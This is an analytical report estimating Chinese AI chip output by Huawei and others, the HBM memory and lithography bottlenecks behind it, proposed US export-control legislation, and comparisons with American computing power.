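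In November 2026, the BIS rule that restricted remote access also increased competition for SMIC's wafers. Until then, a foreign factory could make Chinese-designed chips at 16 nanometres or below without a licence if it verified that each had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule ended this procedure for companies headquartered in China. Designers of phone, car and networking chips who lack a BIS classification or licence may now compete with AI chip companies for SMIC's wafers. Most of the extra demand should arrive in 2027, because each factory has its own design rules and moving a design to a new one takes months.

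SMIC cannot expand quickly in response. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said on 13 November that popular machines now take 16 to 24 months to arrive and scarce ones take longer. *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027* (Pan and Baptista, 2026) reports his forecast that supplies for AI will stay short throughout that year. A popular machine ordered in December 2026 would reach SMIC in April 2028 at the earliest. Using JP Morgan's figure of eight months to produce a wafer, the first finished chips would follow around the end of 2028. Production in fiscal 2027 therefore depends on machines that SMIC already has or has already ordered. American officials could forecast that year's production fairly well if they knew what those machines were.

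Any count based on SMIC's output has a large gap because it omits Huawei's own factories. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Huawei had spent $7.3 billion on chip-making equipment the previous year, and that the factories they believed it owned could together produce more than SMIC by 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two plants dedicated to Huawei that were not yet fully operational in 2026 and whose ownership is unclear. The continuing shortage of Huawei chips suggests that these plants have not yet added much output, though a lack of memory would also explain the shortage.

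### Why memory is scarce

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is harder to make than ordinary memory because the manufacturer has to thin the dies, run vertical connections through them and stack eight or twelve together. Small losses at each step add up. If each layer bonds correctly 97 per cent of the time, 78 per cent of eight-layer stacks will work but only 69 per cent of twelve-layer ones.

CXMT, China's largest memory company, makes most of the country's HBM. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, and would devote 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT has plenty of wafers, since 30,000 is about 9 per cent of its memory wafers, but Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that it had not yet installed the equipment to turn enough of them into HBM.

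Yield is the other difficulty. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Reuters report from October that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E, its most advanced type, was usable. SK Hynix, the market leader, has a yield of about 70 per cent. At a 25 per cent yield, CXMT would need almost three times as much silicon as SK Hynix for each working part of the same design. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3, the previous generation.

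CXMT planned to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of December 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts possible mass production in 2027. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an AI chip, so this memory will matter mainly for 2027 output. The yields Reuters reported make a rapid increase in 2027 less likely, but they do not directly test estimates for 2026, because Huawei's current chips can use the older HBM3.

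Foreign memory is also getting harder to buy. Lin considers HBM a tighter bottleneck than advanced logic, and says Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have reserved nearly all the HBM3E that overseas manufacturers will make in 2027. Chinese companies that buy restricted HBM through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs rose.

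Huawei has partly worked around the shortage with the Ascend 950PR, a version of the 950 with slower memory. It holds 128 gigabytes, as much as the 910C, but has half the bandwidth, 1.6 terabytes a second. The chip can read its whole memory about 12 times a second, compared with 34 for Nvidia's H200. Huawei intends it for processing prompts, where slow memory limits performance less, and saves its HBM for the 950DT, which has the same logic dies and 4 terabytes a second of bandwidth.

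Sources disagree on whether the slower memory is HBM. Epoch AI thinks it resembles LPDDR, the memory in phones, because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the logic dies for HBM. Tom's Hardware describes it as HBM that Huawei developed with CXMT. If it is HBM, China made far more HBM in 2026 than Epoch AI thinks. The 950PR is a covered chip under the AI OVERWATCH Act either way. It performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000, above the threshold of 4,800.

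### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory could support.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 |
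| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

The largest figure, for the 950PR, is Huawei's own target. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the chips, and Epoch AI judged that CXMT could supply the memory. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from Huawei's plans.

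The estimate for the 910C relies on a stockpile of about 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI's assumptions lead to its result as follows:

- Huawei received 80 per cent of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is 166 million gigabytes.
- By the end of 2025 it had made about 300,000 older 910B chips with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128. With a packaging yield of 80 per cent, these used up about 122 million gigabytes.
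- The remaining 45 million gigabytes, at the same packaging yield, would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

Memory smuggled in 2025 let Huawei save enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000. The total depends heavily on the first assumption, Huawei's share of the stacks. If Huawei had received 70 per cent of them, the remainder would have supported only 150,000 chips before the smuggled memory, compared with 410,000 at 90 per cent.

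For Chinese HBM, timing matters most. CXMT's rate of 30,000 wafers a month is for the end of 2026. With a five-month lag, the memory in that year's chips comes from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making much less, so multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give far too many chips. Accounting for the ramp and the lag cuts Epoch AI's estimate for Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

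Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. It looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. Patel and colleagues, who had studied the same two distributors, believed in 2025 that the distributors' sales had returned to normal. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory for the 80,000 chips would cost only about $115 million. A modest smuggling operation could supply that much, but a change in ordinary sales unrelated to China could raise the distributors' revenue by the same amount.

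Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and the older 910C as nearly 0.8, because the newer chip has much less silicon. The 910Cs make up 29 per cent of the units but almost 40 per cent of the computing power. They depend on a stockpile of foreign memory that Epoch AI thinks will run out in 2026. Huawei would then have to make about 670,000 additional Ascend 950s in 2027 to replace the 910Cs' computing power.

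Tom's Hardware rates the 950PR much higher, between the H100 and the H200. It may have compared the 950PR's 4-bit speed with the 8-bit speed of the Nvidia chips, which do not support 4-bit arithmetic. In the 8-bit format, which all three chips support, the 950PR is half as fast as the Nvidia chips.

### Other counts, and why they differ

Epoch AI estimates 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, almost the same as Patel and colleagues' estimate of 805,000. Epoch AI takes much of its data on memory from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement adds little confidence.

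A count of dies can also differ widely from a count of chips, as in the SemiAnalysis figures. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs. The 910C needs two dies and the 910B needs one, for a total of about 2.5 million. But Huawei lacked the memory to turn them all into chips, and it had a separate stock of dies from TSMC. An accurate count of SMIC's dies could thus be three times as large as an accurate count of Huawei's shipments.

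Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT to produce about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's similar figure of 240,000 is for the 950DT, which needs four stacks rather than the 910C's eight, so those chips contain only 960,000 stacks. These stacks hold more memory each, though, and the count excludes CXMT's sales to other companies. The two chip totals differ mainly because Epoch AI includes the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models.

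Huawei's revenue forecast offers a partial check on the figure of 1.5 million chips. The company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders from customers such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the price of a 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan early in the year to more than 80,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, $12 billion would buy between 1.05 and 1.4 million chips at those prices. The 950DT should cost more, which would lower the number. But large customers may get discounts, and Huawei's own cloud business may use chips that aren't recorded as sales, so the total could also be higher. The figure of 1.5 million is possible but probably high.

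Huawei has published only partial figures. It had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems of many linked chips, to over 370 customers by September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each had 384 chips, like Huawei's best-known system, that would be about 384,000 chips. But Huawei did not give the supernodes' sizes, and it also sells chips in ordinary servers. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said that production of its Ascend chips fell far short of demand within China, which indicates that Huawei could sell more chips but not how many it makes.

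Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 chips in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690. It may well miss the target, since its third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as chip supplies tightened. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, Baidu, MetaX, Moore Threads and others also sell AI chips, though some of these are probably too weak to count as covered chips. One supplier told 经济观察报 that Huawei would remain well ahead in 2027 deliveries, with T-Head second. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power that Chinese companies produce. If that holds for 2026, Chinese companies will together make roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents that year.

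TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that Chinese suppliers would win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Their share could rise without any growth in Chinese production if Nvidia sold less there. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) finds severe limits on China's access to advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. More recent evidence on packaging is a little more encouraging for China. JCET, a large Chinese packaging company, has raised its planned investment for 2026 from 11 billion yuan to 18.2 billion, mostly to expand advanced packaging.

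The highest forecast is in *2027年AI增长能见度上升 AI智能体进一步推动CPU／存储需求* (王, 2026), a note from the bank BOCOM International, which assumes that Chinese companies will make five million AI chips in 2027. At four HBM stacks each, these would need 20 million stacks, ten times what Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT in 2026. The forecast is therefore plausible only if it includes millions of chips with slower or less memory. Such chips could be useful, but their number would be a poor guide to China's ability to train large models.

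Assigning chips to a year would be a further problem for the strategy. These estimates use calendar years, but the US fiscal year ends in September. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026, so most of the 320,000 that Epoch AI counts for that year would belong to fiscal 2027. Officials would also have to decide whether China "makes" a chip when SMIC finishes the die, when a packaging company completes the chip or when Huawei ships it. With an eight-month production cycle, that choice could move a large part of one year's output into the next.

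### Huawei's next chips

In September 2025, Huawei published a three-year roadmap for its Ascend AI chips. It planned to launch the 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT in late 2026, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028 (Caixin Global, *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*, 2025). A year later, Huawei split the 960 into two chips. It now plans to launch the 960DT, the training version, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that this brings the training version forward by three quarters and that Huawei has also named a chip for 2029.

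A chip may not ship in large numbers until months after its launch. Huawei launched the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026 but planned full-scale shipments only for the second half. If the 960DT follows the same pattern, it will arrive in volume in late 2027, too late to add much to that fiscal year's total.

Huawei plans to double performance with each of the next two generations, but the 960 uses the same SMIC process as the 950. Most of the gain therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package, with larger dies or more of them. If the 960 had four dies of 400 square millimetres, the wafers in the earlier example would produce 3.8 million chips a year instead of 7.7 million, with about the same total computing power. Huawei could therefore make fewer chips in 2027 while the total computing power it produces stays steady or even rises.

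Huawei's largest 960 supernode will link 4,096 chips, down from the 15,488 Huawei had announced, according to *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*, a report by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. An expert in the report blames shortages of production capacity and HBM. That may be right, but the change is weak evidence about chip output, because Huawei can sell the same number of chips in more and smaller systems, and linking 15,488 of them reliably is hard even without shortages.

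For the longer term, Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, its name for stacking logic dies on top of each other. It would let SMIC fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography machines. Stacking is much easier for phone chips, where Huawei is starting, because smaller dies have higher yields. If 70 per cent of small phone dies work, about half of all two-die stacks will have two good dies (0.7 × 0.7). At the same defect density, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and only about 1 per cent of stacks would have two good dies. Testing dies before stacking them would avoid some of this waste, but it wouldn't raise the yield of the dies themselves. Huawei plans to release the first Ascend chip with LogicFolding in 2030.

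### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, up from around 120,000 in 2026. This requires CXMT to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month and improve its yields. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75 to 65 per cent as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it, and that HBM remains the scarcest part throughout.

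The projection leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Epoch AI saw no sign in Huawei's published plans that it would keep making them. In September 2026, Huawei announced the 960PR. If that chip uses slower memory, as the 950PR does, Huawei's output in 2028 could be well above a million H100-equivalents. Smuggled HBM would also raise output. Epoch AI calculated that Huawei could reach 11 million H100-equivalents by smuggling ten times its domestic supply of HBM, but that would take more than $40 billion worth of memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

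Epoch AI's rough estimate for 2030 is 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that China's factories will start two million memory wafers a month, 30 per cent of them for HBM, and that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980, a chip with no published specifications. Epoch AI calls the wafer figure optimistic. Other analysts expect 1.4 million a month, which would lower the estimate to roughly 8 to 13 million if the other assumptions stayed the same.

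Logic dies could be scarce again by then. Making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would take about 40 to 60 million dies of 400 square millimetres, assuming the Ascend 950's ratio of silicon to performance and the 20 per cent gain in density that Epoch AI expects from SMIC's next process. Even at the favourable defect density of 0.2, SMIC would need to start roughly 50,000 to 80,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips alone. That is most of the 100,000 it reportedly wants within two years, but a small part of the half a million it reportedly wants by 2030. How close SMIC gets to the larger goal depends on how many foreign chip-making machines it can buy or replace with Chinese ones.

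## Chips made without foreign parts or tools

About a third of the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 contain foreign memory, and SMIC prints the logic dies on foreign machines. The AI OVERWATCH Act, by contrast, would require an analysis of what countries of concern could do in AI with only their own chips, made with their own equipment and parts.

### Five degrees of Chinese production

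| Degree | What has to be Chinese | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design | Ascend 910C with logic dies from TSMC and Korean memory |
| 2 | Design and logic dies | Ascend 910C with dies from SMIC and Korean memory; Ascend 950DT with smuggled memory |
| 3 | Design, logic dies and memory | Ascend 950DT with memory from CXMT or XMC; Ascend 950PR, if CXMT makes its memory |
| 4 | All of these, and the machines in the factories | No known AI chip |
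| 5 | All of these, and the machines' components and the factories' materials | No known AI chip |

Two chips with the same name can belong to different degrees, depending on which parts Huawei had in stock when each was made. The act's wording describes the fifth degree. Most public estimates of "Chinese" output include everything from the first degree up.

### The Ascend 910C and the dies from TSMC

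In 2025, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI cites these findings as evidence that Huawei relies on foreign parts. A teardown covers only a few samples, so it cannot show how many 910Cs have TSMC dies.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, a Chinese company. Patel and colleagues also say the purchases violated the controls, and estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on its export blacklist in January 2025, but the listing alone does not establish that Sophgo supplied Huawei.

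That would be enough for every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues put those shipments at 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Those chips contain about 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million if a fifth of its packages failed. SMIC was making dies too, so some of the chips probably had more Chinese-made content than the ones TechInsights examined. But Huawei's output in those years is poor evidence of how many chips it could have made with SMIC's dies alone.

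### Why SMIC is stuck near 5 to 7 nanometres

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The finest pattern it can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, and k cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. ASML's best deep ultraviolet machines use 193-nanometre light and immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. Their smallest half-pitch is about 36 nanometres (0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35). An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine with 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33 can reach about 10 nanometres.

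The tightest wires in a 7-nanometre process have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres ("7 nanometres" is a trade name, not a measurement). An EUV machine can print them in one exposure, but an immersion machine needs at least two passes or an equivalent technique. At 5 nanometres the wires are closer together, and an immersion machine may need three or four passes.

Each extra exposure takes up machine time. If SMIC's immersion machines could do a million exposures a month, they could process 25,000 wafers at 40 exposures each but fewer than 17,000 at 60. The exposures also have to line up to within a few nanometres, and every added step can ruin some dies. If each of 40 added steps ruined 0.5 per cent of the remaining dies, 18 per cent would be lost.

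A government can choose to pay these costs. Patel and colleagues think that ASML's NXT:1980, an older immersion machine that Chinese factories could still buy in 2025, can make 7-nanometre-class chips and probably finer ones if someone subsidises the slow production and low yield. Epoch AI expects SMIC's chips to be no finer than a 5-nanometre equivalent until at least the end of the decade.

China is trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI said it expected no usable Chinese machine until after 2030. Turning a prototype into a production machine, which has to run day and night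 with few breakdowns, takes much more work.

### Chinese machines, step by step

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and China's equipment makers are much better at some than at others. The last column of the table is a rough ranking because these companies' sales figures mix machines for advanced chips with machines for old ones.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese suppliers | Chinese position |
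|---|---|---|---|
| Etching (removing material) | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | AMEC, Naura | Strong; AMEC has supplied TSMC |
| Deposition (adding thin films) | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | Good for many films, weaker for the hardest |
| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Hwatsing | Fairly strong |
| Bonding dies for packaging | Besi, EV Group | Naura, which unveiled a hybrid bonder in March 2026 | New |
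| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | Skyverse | Weak |
| Lithography | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Weakest |

Multiple patterning helps SMIC because it replaces some of the work of a better lithography machine with extra etching and deposition, where Chinese suppliers are strongest. The technique still requires an immersion lithography machine. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up linked to SiCarrier. Patel and colleagues describe SiCarrier as a company Huawei created to copy foreign tools.

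Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese officials were telling chipmakers that at least half the equipment for new capacity had to be Chinese, with looser treatment for advanced lines where no Chinese machine was available. But the share of spending that goes to Chinese equipment is a poor measure of independence. A factory that bought 90 per cent of its equipment in China and its lithography machines from ASML would still need ASML to print any layer of a chip.

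Foreign companies' sales suggest China still depends on them heavily. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). In 2025 several important Japanese suppliers earned well over 40 per cent of their revenue in China. At Besi, the Dutch leader in one kind of bonding machine, China's share of sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. US controls do not explicitly cover most bonding machines, and Epoch AI thinks this is one reason Huawei is betting on stacked dies.

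### Taking the foreign inputs away

**Stockpiled dies.** Without TSMC's dies, Huawei would have made far fewer chips in 2024 and 2025. The loss in 2026 would probably be small, because Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out by about June and thought SMIC would have enough capacity by then to replace it. In fiscal 2027, going without these dies should barely reduce Huawei's chip production.

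Doing without foreign parts could reduce China's AI chip output further if the analysis covers whole data centres. Patel and colleagues inferred in 2025 that TSMC was still making network switches and server processors for Huawei through shell companies, though this was not an official finding. If they were right, SMIC would have to make those chips too, on the same lines that make Ascend dies.

Based on Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, removing the 430,000 Ascend 910Cs and 80,000 Ascend 950DTs that use smuggled foreign memory would cut Huawei's output from 1.5 million chips to 990,000. Computing power would fall proportionally more, from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 500,000, because the 910C is the more powerful chip. Three-quarters of the remaining chips are 950PRs with slow memory. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, 14 per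 cent of the original total.

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China would have no domestic AI chip industry without foreign HBM. Because of the 950PR, that claim is now too strong, at least for processing prompts. For training large models, it still looks roughly right in 2026, but it becomes less accurate each year that CXMT expands.

**Servicing and spare parts.** No public estimate exists of what SMIC or CXMT would lose if foreign engineers and parts stopped coming. Output would decline gradually as machines drifted out of adjustment and broke down. If a tenth of SMIC's working immersion machines failed each year and nobody could repair them, 73 per cent would still be running after three years. If the defect density also rose from 0.2 to 0.3 per square centimetre, each wafer would give 43 good Ascend 950 dies instead of 64. Together, the two effects would roughly halve the supply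 of dies (0.73 × 43 ÷ 64 = 0.49).

Nobody outside the factories knows whether those assumptions are roughly accurate. American companies already face tight limits on servicing advanced Chinese factories, yet SMIC has kept expanding, so Chinese engineers can evidently do some of the servicing themselves. Immersion machines would be harder for them to service. SMIC may also have spare logic capacity, whereas a broken machine on CXMT's HBM line would reduce the output of finished AI chips almost at once.

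If China lost access to every foreign chipmaking machine tomorrow, it would make no AI chips of the current kind, because no Chinese lithography machine is known to be printing them in volume. An estimate of what Chinese machines could do after a few years of adjustment would be more useful, but none is public.

Google's first AI chip, from 2015, gives some idea of how such chips might perform. It used a 28-nanometre process, which immersion machines can print without the most complex patterning, and did 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 736, about a twentieth of an H100's. It could run trained models but not train them, and its memory was very slow. China would need almost 11 million such chips to match the 500,000 H100-equivalents above, though a modern design would do better on the same process. A chip with a TPP of 736 would fall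 below the AI OVERWATCH thresholds, so the strategy's count of covered chips would not include any of these, even if a factory made millions.

**Foreign components and materials.** A Chinese machine may still contain foreign valves, pumps, lenses or lasers. Japanese companies also dominate the supply of light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips. Patel and colleagues say existing controls would not stop VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum parts, from selling to China. An estimate for this stage would need the parts list of each Chinese machine. Intelligence agencies might be able to get these lists, but outside researchers mostly cannot.

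The strategy would have to set a date for these removals, because the effect depends on how long Beijing has to prepare. Suddenly losing all foreign machines in 2027 would be a disaster for Chinese AI, but losing them after ten years of preparation might not be.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The MATCH Act, one of the three chip measures that negotiators attached to the defence bill, is about machines. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it in April 2026 as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026). That version would work in this order:

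1. Within 60 days, officials list the equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality close to the market leader's. The list has to include all immersion lithography machines, and the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections in HBM.
2. The United States presses allies to ban sales of this equipment to all of China, and to refuse licences for anything sold to, or serviced at, the factories of SMIC, CXMT, Huawei and certain others.
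3. After 150 days, or 240 with a waiver, the United States imposes the same controls itself on companies in any country that has not agreed.

The law would give the United States jurisdiction over any foreign machine with American content, however little. ASML is exposed because it makes light sources in San Diego. The law would expire after five years and would exempt factories in China that foreign companies already own and run.

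The act would not affect stockpiled dies or memory, because they are not machines. It would mainly affect servicing and the supply of new machines to SMIC and CXMT, and would leave installed machines in place. The original bill also treated Chinese equipment makers as restricted facilities, which would have cut them off from foreign components. The first list would also be useful for the AI OVERWATCH strategy, because it would officially record which machines China cannot replace.

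Baumgartner soon offered a milder version of the bill. According to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026), it kept the countrywide ban on immersion machines but dropped one on cryogenic etching tools. It still required licences for servicing, but officials would no longer have to refuse them. That change could matter more than dropping the etching tools, because SMIC could keep its machines running if officials routinely granted the licences. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the servicing clause as the critical part of the bill.

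The negotiated US defence bill would press allies to stop maintaining tools at Chinese chip factories, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of press reports. The summary does not specify which licensing policy would apply.

A deadline for allies also gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply, and Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China before the deadline. Lithography machines are harder to stockpile quickly because popular equipment now takes 16 months or more to arrive, but ASML could still deliver machines that Chinese factories had already ordered. In April the Republican chair of the House China committee warned that ASML planned to start shipping some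 deep ultraviolet machines to China by the autumn (Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026)).

### Objections from allies and equipment makers

The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what Dutch companies may sell. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). He left for Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also said that allies should agree on export limits together. Dutch opposition matters because Dutch and Japanese engineers do much of the servicing that the bill would restrict, and Washington would find the rules hard to enforce without their governments' help.

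The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also called the act "unnecessary", given the rules already in place (ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026)). That argument is less convincing, because ASML needs a licence only to sell its more advanced immersion machines to certain Chinese companies (van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026)), and Patel and colleagues think the older models are good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

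The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the act could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of ASML's sales. That is roughly all of ASML's Chinese business, assuming China accounts for a fifth of its revenue (about €6.5 billion of the €32.7 billion total in 2025). Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere because demand is strong. Smaller suppliers may find it harder to replace their Chinese sales.

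American equipment makers have long complained that their Dutch and Japanese rivals can make sales that US rules forbid American companies to make. Matching Dutch and Japanese controls would end that advantage. But the first version of the bill also added new bans on American equipment, and it alarmed the industry in the United States as well as abroad.

The hardest question about the immersion ban is how broad it should be. A countrywide ban would also affect Chinese factories that use the same machines to make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. According to IO+, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the proposal too broad and wanted Congress to amend it before approving it. Supporters such as Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, argue that without the ban China could build enough domestic production to cancel the benefit of the chip controls.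 A narrower ban would require knowing which factory each machine ends up in, and a machine sold for car chips can be moved to an AI chip line without crossing a border.

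## Comparing national computing power

A count of Chinese chips is of little use to a licensing official until she compares it with American computing power. Depending on what she compares, China's share can be 25 per cent or below 3 per cent, even though the estimates do not contradict each other.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

By number of chips, Huawei is not hopelessly far behind. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. To compare their power, Epoch AI divides each chip's speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The average Huawei chip comes to 0.59 H100s and the average Nvidia chip to 3.9:

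Huawei: 1.5 million × 0.59 = about 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia: 5.9 million × 3.9 = about 23 million H100-equivalents

880,000 ÷ 23 million = 3.8 per cent

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's share is only 6 per cent. On Epoch AI's numbers, a hundredfold increase in production would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Nvidia might make in 2028. These figures don't support the claim in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the same increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

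Counting other chip designers widens the gap. The other Chinese companies raise China's 2026 output to only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. The smaller firms' chips are mostly weak. ChinaTalk estimates that Alibaba's T-Head had sold 470,000 chips at the time of its count, with the combined computing power of only 70,500 H100s.

American-designed output also includes large numbers of AI chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026, which allows a rough estimate of the other designers' output. If they got as much computing power from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, total American-designed output would be about 44 million H100-equivalents, and if they got half as much, about 34 million. China's share would then be between 2.5 and 3.3 per cent.

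### Performance on paper and in use

The H100-equivalent measures computing power by the arithmetic speed listed on a chip's datasheet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind many of these comparisons, calls it an imperfect proxy for real performance.

Software probably makes Huawei's position worse than the 3.8 per cent figure suggests. Software matters a great deal even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which Nvidia's GB300 system produced almost five times as much text per chip with one serving program as with another. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. There is no public figure for how much speed Huawei's customers lose on average, so the strategy would need tests of the same model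 on both companies' chips.

Measuring by memory bandwidth improves Huawei's position. The combined bandwidth of all 1.5 million Huawei chips equals that of about 1.15 million H100s, between 5 and 6 per cent of Nvidia's total. The choice of measure matters even more for the Nvidia H20s that China has already bought, which have little arithmetic power but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million of them, equivalent to 224,000 H100s by arithmetic but about 1.8 million by bandwidth (4 terabytes a second against the H100's 3.35). The strategy should give both figures, because arithmetic is the better guide to training capacity and bandwidth is the better guide to capacity for generating answers.

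### The installed stock

A year's production differs from the stock of chips a country has, but the gap is smaller for AI chips than for most equipment because the stock is so young. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70 per cent of it is less than a year old. At 2.5-fold growth, which is closer to the recent pace, 60 per cent would be.

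ChinaTalk puts the stock of AI chips in China at about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, 904,000 of them from Chinese designers and the rest imported legally or smuggled. That is 9 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the main designers had sold worldwide. Using customs records and Chinese production data, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that since 2022 about 10 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, a ratio of about seven to one.

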